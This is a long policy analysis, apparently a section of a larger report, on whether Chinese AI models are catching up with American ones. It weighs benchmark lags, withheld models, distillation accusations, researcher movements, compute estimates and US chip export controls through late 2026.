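Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had largely closed. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led a leaderboard in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 trailed it by 2.7%.

Like the ranking that Abiri cited, this leaderboard records which of two answers users prefer. A gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The votes are good evidence about everyday use, but many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes may not show larger gaps on harder work.

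The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing anyone's preferences.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also publishes the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. The downward trend is informative, but a percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test.

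The estimated lag can vary widely with the index used, even for one model in one week. The analyst scaling01 applied the same method to two indexes and placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short programming problems, areas where Chinese companies have concentrated their efforts, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That may well be the right measure for a business choosing a model, but Epoch's index is more relevant to the argument about national leads.

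### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag shrank a great deal between 2022 and early 2025. Chow reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when ChatGPT came out. By Epoch's measure, the lead was 14 months in May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 cut it to about four months in January 2025.

Since then, the lag on broad tests has shown no clear trend. In the table above, the first five lags have the same average as the last five. The trend lines that scaling01 fitted to Epoch's scores in July 2026 were six months apart and never met. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the Chinese line would overtake the American one in late 2027. The British institute did find that the lag for open models, which was six to ten months at the start of 2025, had narrowed somewhat.

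The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Before reasoning models, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 8 points.

In the autumn of 2026, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily, a state newspaper, that Chinese models trailed American ones by two to three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

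American companies have also released better models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Kimi K3 had the highest Chinese score in Epoch's September data, at 157. It trails GPT-6 Astra by nearly 9 points, which corresponds to a lag of about seven and a half months. That probably overstates the current lag, because Chinese companies have released newer models since September.

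### Models that companies hold back

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the comparisons understate the American lead.

Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, before the model launched for a limited group of partners on 7 April. From Anthropic's published results, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index, roughly level with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of about that ability three and a half months before the company released one to the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores almost as high, came out in April, so the lead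 over the best public model from any company was nearer two months.

Adding two or three months to the usual lag gives eight or nine months. In July, scaling01 projected a longer lag from the Chinese trend line, expecting a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch and more than a year after Anthropic's staff first had it. The forecast may be too pessimistic about China, because it relies on the analyst's preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's score, and Epoch later published a score almost 2 points higher.

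Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and nobody outside knows how good they are, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two countries' release delays. American companies probably hold their models back for longer, partly because they do more safety testing. scaling01 thinks the extra testing could account for about a month.

When American companies withhold models, the public lag can also seem to shrink even though nothing has changed inside the laboratories. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because American companies were holding back their next models, and predicted that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 would be "entirely different beasts". Those models did restore a large gap when they were released. But their scores are close to where Epoch's existing trend line would have put them in the autumn, so they continued the earlier pace of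 progress.

The two arguments against American rules depend on different measures of the lag. The futility argument is about what people can get from China despite an American rule, so the relevant lag is that of public Chinese models. The lost-lead argument is about what each country could do with its best systems, including unreleased ones, and no outsider has a reliable measurement of those.

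## How AI capabilities spread: published models, copying and people

When a Chinese company matches an American model six months later, its engineers may have read about the methods, trained on the American model's answers, hired people who had built something similar, or solved the problem themselves. How the company caught up matters for both arguments against American rules, because a country that depends on copying will slow down whenever the country it copies does. American rules can make some kinds of copying harder but can do almost nothing about what Chinese researchers discover independently.

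### Published research

When a paper describes a method and shows that it works, its readers don't have to repeat the experiments that failed. Anyone with enough skill and compute can then reproduce the result. For example, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing developed ResNet, a design that made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma of Carnegie China, reports that the ResNet paper is the most cited of this century and that its central idea is in almost every generative AI model. Kaiming He now has posts at MIT and Google DeepMind.

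Leading AI companies now publish less about their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that the leading companies' methods now spread mainly when staff change jobs, when secrets leak, or when someone else has the same idea. The companies became secretive largely for commercial reasons, so a secrecy law would change little at those companies. It would do more damage to American universities, and Chinese laboratories could still publish whatever they liked. No law can hide that a method works once a company sells a product based on it, which is how o1 helped OpenAI's competitors.

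### Open-weight releases

The evidence is clearest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Congress could ban American companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. That would stop Chinese developers from building on those models for free, but it would not remove models already published, and most of the leading open models are now Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated these Chinese models with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses increasingly adopt them because they are cheap and easy to customise. A ban on using them would be hard to enforce because users can rename a model and build it into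 other products without disclosing where it came from. It would also be unpopular with American start-ups, nearly 200 of which have urged Washington not to cut off access, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper.

The Chinese government is better placed than the US government to close this route. China has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

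### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a model usually accesses it through a paid account. The developer asks the model questions that test the skill it wants to copy, discards the bad answers, and trains a student model on the rest. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. The strong model can also score the student's attempts, and those scores serve as the reward in further training.

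A few thousand answers from one AI model can be enough to help train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

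Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the copier still needs a capable model of its own to train. Judging by the amount of text copied, distillation also seems to be a finishing step in training. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens", while developers train frontier models on trillions. For example, 17 billion copied tokens would be 0.1% of a 17-trillion-token training run. But a worked solution to a hard programming problem can teach a model far more than a random web page of the same length.

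### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

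In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (under its other name, Z.AI) to the list, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They say distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development and greatly shortens it.

The advisory says that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The dates are wrong as written, because R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August, but the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so this data probably shaped only the last stage of training. The data could still have helped,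 since a model acquires much of its skill at agent tasks in that stage.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. As Chen and Li report, its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies also distilled Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu that month, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

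Much of the ministry's reply is compatible with the accusation. Distillation is legal in itself, and Anthropic agrees it is legitimate. The dispute is about fake accounts and breaches of contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls it already favoured. Still, its account is specific, and the ministry's reply does not address the details.

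Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The number of exchanges isn't enough to settle the question. Someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese companies can do. If the official is right, the futility argument is much weaker, because Chinese companies have been catching up mainly by copying American models.

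American rules could make distillation more expensive. Congress could require AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to verify their customers and share information about suspicious accounts. The three agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, although this would mislead honest customers suspected by mistake. Banning accounts one by one doesn't achieve much. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one it lost.

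Chinese companies can also buy other people's conversations with American models. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct access. A company can prevent distillation completely only by keeping its model away from outside users, which would mean not selling access to it.

### Theft of weights and secrets

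A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities without training anything, but still needs compute to run it. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Stolen notes on training methods are less useful right away, but they can help with the next model as well as the current one.

Outsiders know least about this route, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce a theft. Pilz and colleagues describe such theft as something competitors or governments might attempt, and the distillation allegations of 2026 concern models' answers, not their weights. The evidence of trade secret theft is firmer. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips while he secretly worked with Chinese companies, and a jury later convicted him.

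American regulation can do more about theft than about any other way AI capabilities spread, because the companies that hold the weights of closed American models are subject to American law. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain in their safety plans how they secure unreleased weights. A safety rule that improved this security would protect the American lead, contrary to the claim that such rules can only shrink it.

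### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheap

Even without copying, an ability that only one company can afford today will soon be cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The study tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score, which fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

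In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This example is extreme, since at the average pace the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time. The price of reaching a given score tends to fall fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to about five-fold a year two years later. The first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. Better chips and algorithms also lower costs, and developers distil their own large models into small ones.

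These prices cover running a model on a test, not the cost of training it, and some AI companies sell at a loss. Estimates of how fast prices fall also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about three-fold on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Still, prices are clearly falling, which supports the futility argument's claim that no country can keep a *fixed* capability scarce for long.

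But the leading models also improve. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes that leading developers also cut the price of any given level of capability, and concludes that open models threaten them less than it seems (Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). In the example above, OpenAI itself released the cheaper model that undercut its expensive one.

### How capabilities can spread while a lead persists

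Pilz and colleagues turned this idea into a simple model of training. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* that money buys, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of the algorithms determines the resulting performance *p*, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Combining the two gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so a dollar buys more performance every year.

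This has two consequences. A given level of performance costs less to reach, so existing capabilities spread to more developers, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can create new capabilities, which the paper calls the performance effect.

Suppose that, with technology held fixed, each level of ability takes ten times as much compute as the one below it, and that technical progress makes a dollar of training ten times as effective every two years. The second assumption is close to the historical pace. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly four-fold a year. Suppose also that a leader spends $1 billion on each model, a follower $100 million and a small group $1 million.

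| Year | Leader's level | Follower's level | Small group's level | Cost of reaching level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 8 | $100 million |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 9 | $10 million |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | 10 | $1 million |

After six years everyone has reached level 10, but the leader is as far ahead as at the start. The follower is always two years behind because a dollar takes two years to become ten times as effective. If efficiency improved twice as fast, the follower would be one year behind but still one level below the leader.

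The example shows a weakness in Abiri's case against a durable lead. He argues that AI capabilities spread "like wildfire", and he is right if he means particular capabilities. But the spread of particular capabilities does not show that the leader loses its place. For that, he needs his other evidence that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank, which comes mostly from before 2025.

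In the model, spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, and developers use only what they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true. The leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many discoveries to themselves, which widens the gap, but open weights and distillation let followers skip much of the cost. Pilz and colleagues also note that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because the leader can't improve any further. But in a contest such as high-speed trading, even a slight advantage can win most of the profit.

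Rising efficiency also weakens any rule with a fixed compute threshold. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If frontier models improved at that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter as many in 18 months, and a company could then build it without counting as a frontier developer under SB 53.

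### Where leading researchers train and work

Researchers know things that no paper contains, such as which training methods failed and how to fix a training run that is going wrong. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), has the best data on where they work. It traces more than 10,000 researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree.

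| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

More of these researchers now work in China than in the United States. But the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in the 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. The United States has 30 Chinese-origin researchers for every American-origin researcher in China.

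The change since 2022 may look larger than it is. OpenAI and its competitors now publish little, so many of their best people no longer appear at conferences, and the survey probably undercounts American talent. The 2025 sample was also much larger than the earlier one.

Ma's November *Washington Post* article looks at how much American AI companies depend on Chinese-trained researchers. It cites an *Economist* analysis which found that 15% of GPT-5's contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese university. According to a leaked list, half the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

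### DeepSeek's staff

China can also produce a strong team at home. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, traced the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main technical papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some American experience, and 63% of those had spent only one year in the United States, according to Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. The 31 people who worked on all five papers were experienced researchers, averaging over 1,500 citations each.

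The update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), found 80 contributors who had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. They were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most are now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned.

These figures show that American training helped DeepSeek, but they are weak evidence of how often Chinese researchers leave America. The sample omits most of those who stayed, because someone working at Google or OpenAI is unlikely to have written a DeepSeek paper. Carnegie's broader survey is a better guide, and it finds that nearly a third of Chinese-origin researchers work outside China. The Hoover study's stronger result is that so many of DeepSeek's authors never left China. No American visa rule or employment law could have kept their knowledge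 out of the country.

### Visas and travel limits

In 2020, Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. He wanted to stop them from taking sensitive knowledge home. Carnegie's survey suggests that more Chinese researchers now stay in China partly because of tighter visa rules and the growing number of jobs there. Ma wants the order repealed because rapid American progress depends heavily on Chinese talent.

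A researcher who comes to the United States may help American companies, take methods back to China, or do both. A visa ban prevents that transfer of methods, but it also deprives American companies of the researcher's help. The people it excludes can still work for DeepSeek or Alibaba, and many Chinese laboratories no longer need American training to do good work. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Hoover's researchers, that visa curbs and export controls alone cannot close the talent gap.

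China also restricts movement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information about Chinese progress. Such limits make it harder for American companies to recruit, so they may help China keep people whom American visa rules would have admitted.

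### Whether talent or compute is scarcer

China has about 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States about 14,000, according to figures from the research company Digital Science reported by 凤凰网. The number of researchers is probably not the main limit on progress, or China would be ahead. The writer Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that China's great constraint is compute, of which the United States has roughly seven times as much. He thinks that without this constraint China would have almost every other advantage. He also notes that access to compute helps draw Chinese researchers to American laboratories.

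The first argument for the importance of talent is that headcounts are a poor measure of quality. DeepSeek had a core team of a few dozen people and matched o1 within four months despite American chip controls. Companies with plenty of chips still compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Educating a generation of scientists also takes much longer than building a data centre. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, and no American government could close that gap quickly.

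The scarcer input is probably compute in China and researchers in the United States. China has many good researchers who lack the compute to test their ideas, so extra chips would help it more than extra people. The United States has far more compute but relies on researchers from abroad to use it well. Losing a large share of them would be a serious setback and hard to reverse.

Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a leader in AI with sufficiently capable models could run many copies of them as automated researchers to improve chips and algorithms. To the extent that this works, a country can use compute to make up for a shortage of people, and China's larger supply of researchers will be less of an advantage.

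## Computing power and export controls

Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than any other input, and it is also the input a government can most easily count and withhold. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services abroad. Those controls are therefore a four-year test of whether an American rule can affect what China builds.

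### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Any number of people can use a published method at once, but a chip in an American data centre isn't available to anyone else. Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running at full speed. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of that memory. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the finest circuits. Because these suppliers are concentrated in a few countries, a handful of governments can cut off a buyer if they cooperate.

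Large data centres are also hard to hide. Going by the server figures in Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would draw up to about 130 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Small quantities are easier to hide, since a server with eight chips fits in a crate. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet doesn't have to import any.

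### How much compute each country has

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a full count of its country's computing power. The most detailed estimate for China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up every kind of chip that Chinese companies can use. It gives the total in units of the H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022.

| Source of China's compute | Best estimate, in H100s | Likely range |
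|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain. News of an alleged scheme by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

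Analysts usually estimate American computing power as a share of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers have produced the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. It has also put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 70%, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. Those figures imply that the United States has the equivalent of 14 million H100s, which is five times the Chinese total, or nearly eight times if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count as Chinese. Differences in how those rented chips are counted probably explain a good part of the spread among Western estimates. Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives a range of nine to 12, and the think tank RAND's estimate of up to ten covers only high-performance clusters.

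One Chinese count gave China 39% of the world's "intelligent" computing capacity and the United States 31%. The figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), as reported in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025). The translators of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, an earlier paper in the series, describe CAICT as a state think tank under China's industry ministry.

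Chinese and Western sources give similar figures for the computing power inside China. The official total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, and an H100 performs about that many at the 16-bit precision that Chinese statistics normally use. The official total is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

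The disagreement is about the United States. CAICT's percentages, applied to that total, would give the United States 1.3 million H100s, less than a tenth of what American designers produced in 2025 alone. CAICT's count may be old, and it may have missed many American data centres, because most belong to private companies and no agency publishes a national total. Chinese officials no longer seem to believe CAICT's count. The National Data Administration, which published the 1.59 million figure, ranks China second. In September 2026 Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, according to Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. His figures seem to cover all computing, not just AI chips.

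Some stranger claims come from comparing figures measured in different ways. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an official total of 1,882 exaflops with China's entries on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The list measures performance in more precise and therefore slower arithmetic, in which the official total would be only 120 to 230 exaflops. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the list.

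### Training one model and running many copies

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 25,000 H100s about four months, assuming the chips run at about 40% of their top speed, as they usually do in a large cluster. China has far more chips than that, so a Chinese company could train such a model despite the shortage. The shortage limits how many larger runs the country can attempt, how many companies can attempt them and how many experiments they can run. The Institute for Progress thinks that most of the compute leading laboratories use for development now goes to internal research rather than to training the models they release. A company short of chips will therefore find it easier to repeat a result that others have shown to be possible than to explore new ideas.

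Running a model often depends more on the speed of a chip's memory than on its arithmetic, because the chip has to read through the model's weights again to write each new token. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. The table above converts chips by arithmetic alone, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s, and the total understates how many copies of a model China can run. Li reports that researchers at China Telecom expect running models to grow to 80% of China's compute market by 2029.

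### The controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The first broad export controls covered chips that combined high arithmetic power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic power but slower connections, and sold them to China. Washington restricted those chips a year later, and Nvidia released the H20. ChinaTalk's figures show how much Nvidia legally sold to China under each rule.

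| Period | Nvidia chips on legal sale in China | Number bought | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In the first year of the controls, China legally bought more than twice as much computing power from Nvidia as in the previous two years. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, but the controls plainly didn't restrict China's purchases.

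The Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It had banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April, but by August it had agreed to license them. Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the chip, either to create customers for Chinese chipmakers or to bargain for a better one.

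Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China on 8 December 2025, according to MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The H200 is an older design than Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, but it has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. President Trump declined to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market.

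On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. The new rules let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which AI Frontiers estimates could allow up to two million chips. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s before the change, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). ChinaTalk left these orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators.

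### What smuggling and sales do to the flow of new chips

In October 2025, when the administration was considering the B30A, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimated how much new compute each country would gain in 2026. It expected American designers to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's top chip at the time, and Chinese designers the equivalent of 167,000. American customers would buy three-quarters of the American chips, or 5.17 million. Without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would therefore gain 31 times as much compute as China. If China smuggled 4% of American output, the share it is estimated to have smuggled in 2024, it would gain another 276,000 and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12 to one.

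| Scenario for 2026 | New American compute for each unit of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, smuggling continues | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, as B30As | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| China stockpiles, buying 45% | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| All American designers sell to China on a large scale | 0.9 to 1.6 |

The high end of each range applies if factories can make extra chips for China, and the low end applies if every chip for China means one fewer for everyone else.

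These figures count only newly added chips. The Institute put the existing American stock of AI supercomputers at about five times China's. Adding 11 American chips for every Chinese one would raise that ratio, and adding three would lower it. B30A sales would therefore have shrunk the American lead in total compute, while smuggling only slows its growth.

The H200 falls between these cases. Two million H200s have about the arithmetic power of 530,000 B300s. By the Institute's method, selling those H200s would cut the ratio from 31 to about seven, or to about five if smuggling continued.

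Chinese statistics allow a rough check. China's official AI compute total was 788 exaflops in June 2025, according to Tao, and Li reports that it grew by 177% over the following year, the equivalent of adding about 1.4 million H100s. Based on the Institute's production figures, American customers added the equivalent of about 15 million over the same period, or 11 times as much. This agrees with the smuggling scenario, but the match may be partly luck, since the official total includes legal imports and may include older equipment that was only recently registered.

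### Megaspeed and the rule on remote access

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia.

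In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The same month, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The case also showed that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had policed the shipment of chips much more closely than their rental. On 16 November, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that someone else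 wrote.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their advanced chips to provide significant compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

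The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports. They aren't exempt from the first, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

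If BIS refuses most licences, the effect could be large. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide over a third of China's compute, more than any other source. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said it would help protect America's lead.

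Lawyers expect disputes over the threshold, over which data centres count as linked, and over BIS's assertions about the legality of past rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Evasion also seems likely. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which gives customers a reason to hide behind shell companies. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, and the chips that run them can often do other work. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay criticising the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, argued that no Chinese military company would trust sensitive data to a foreign cloud, so controls of this kind mostly hurt civilian users. That may be true of military data, but a general-purpose model trained abroad can be transferred to China afterwards.

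### Chinese chipmaking in late 2026

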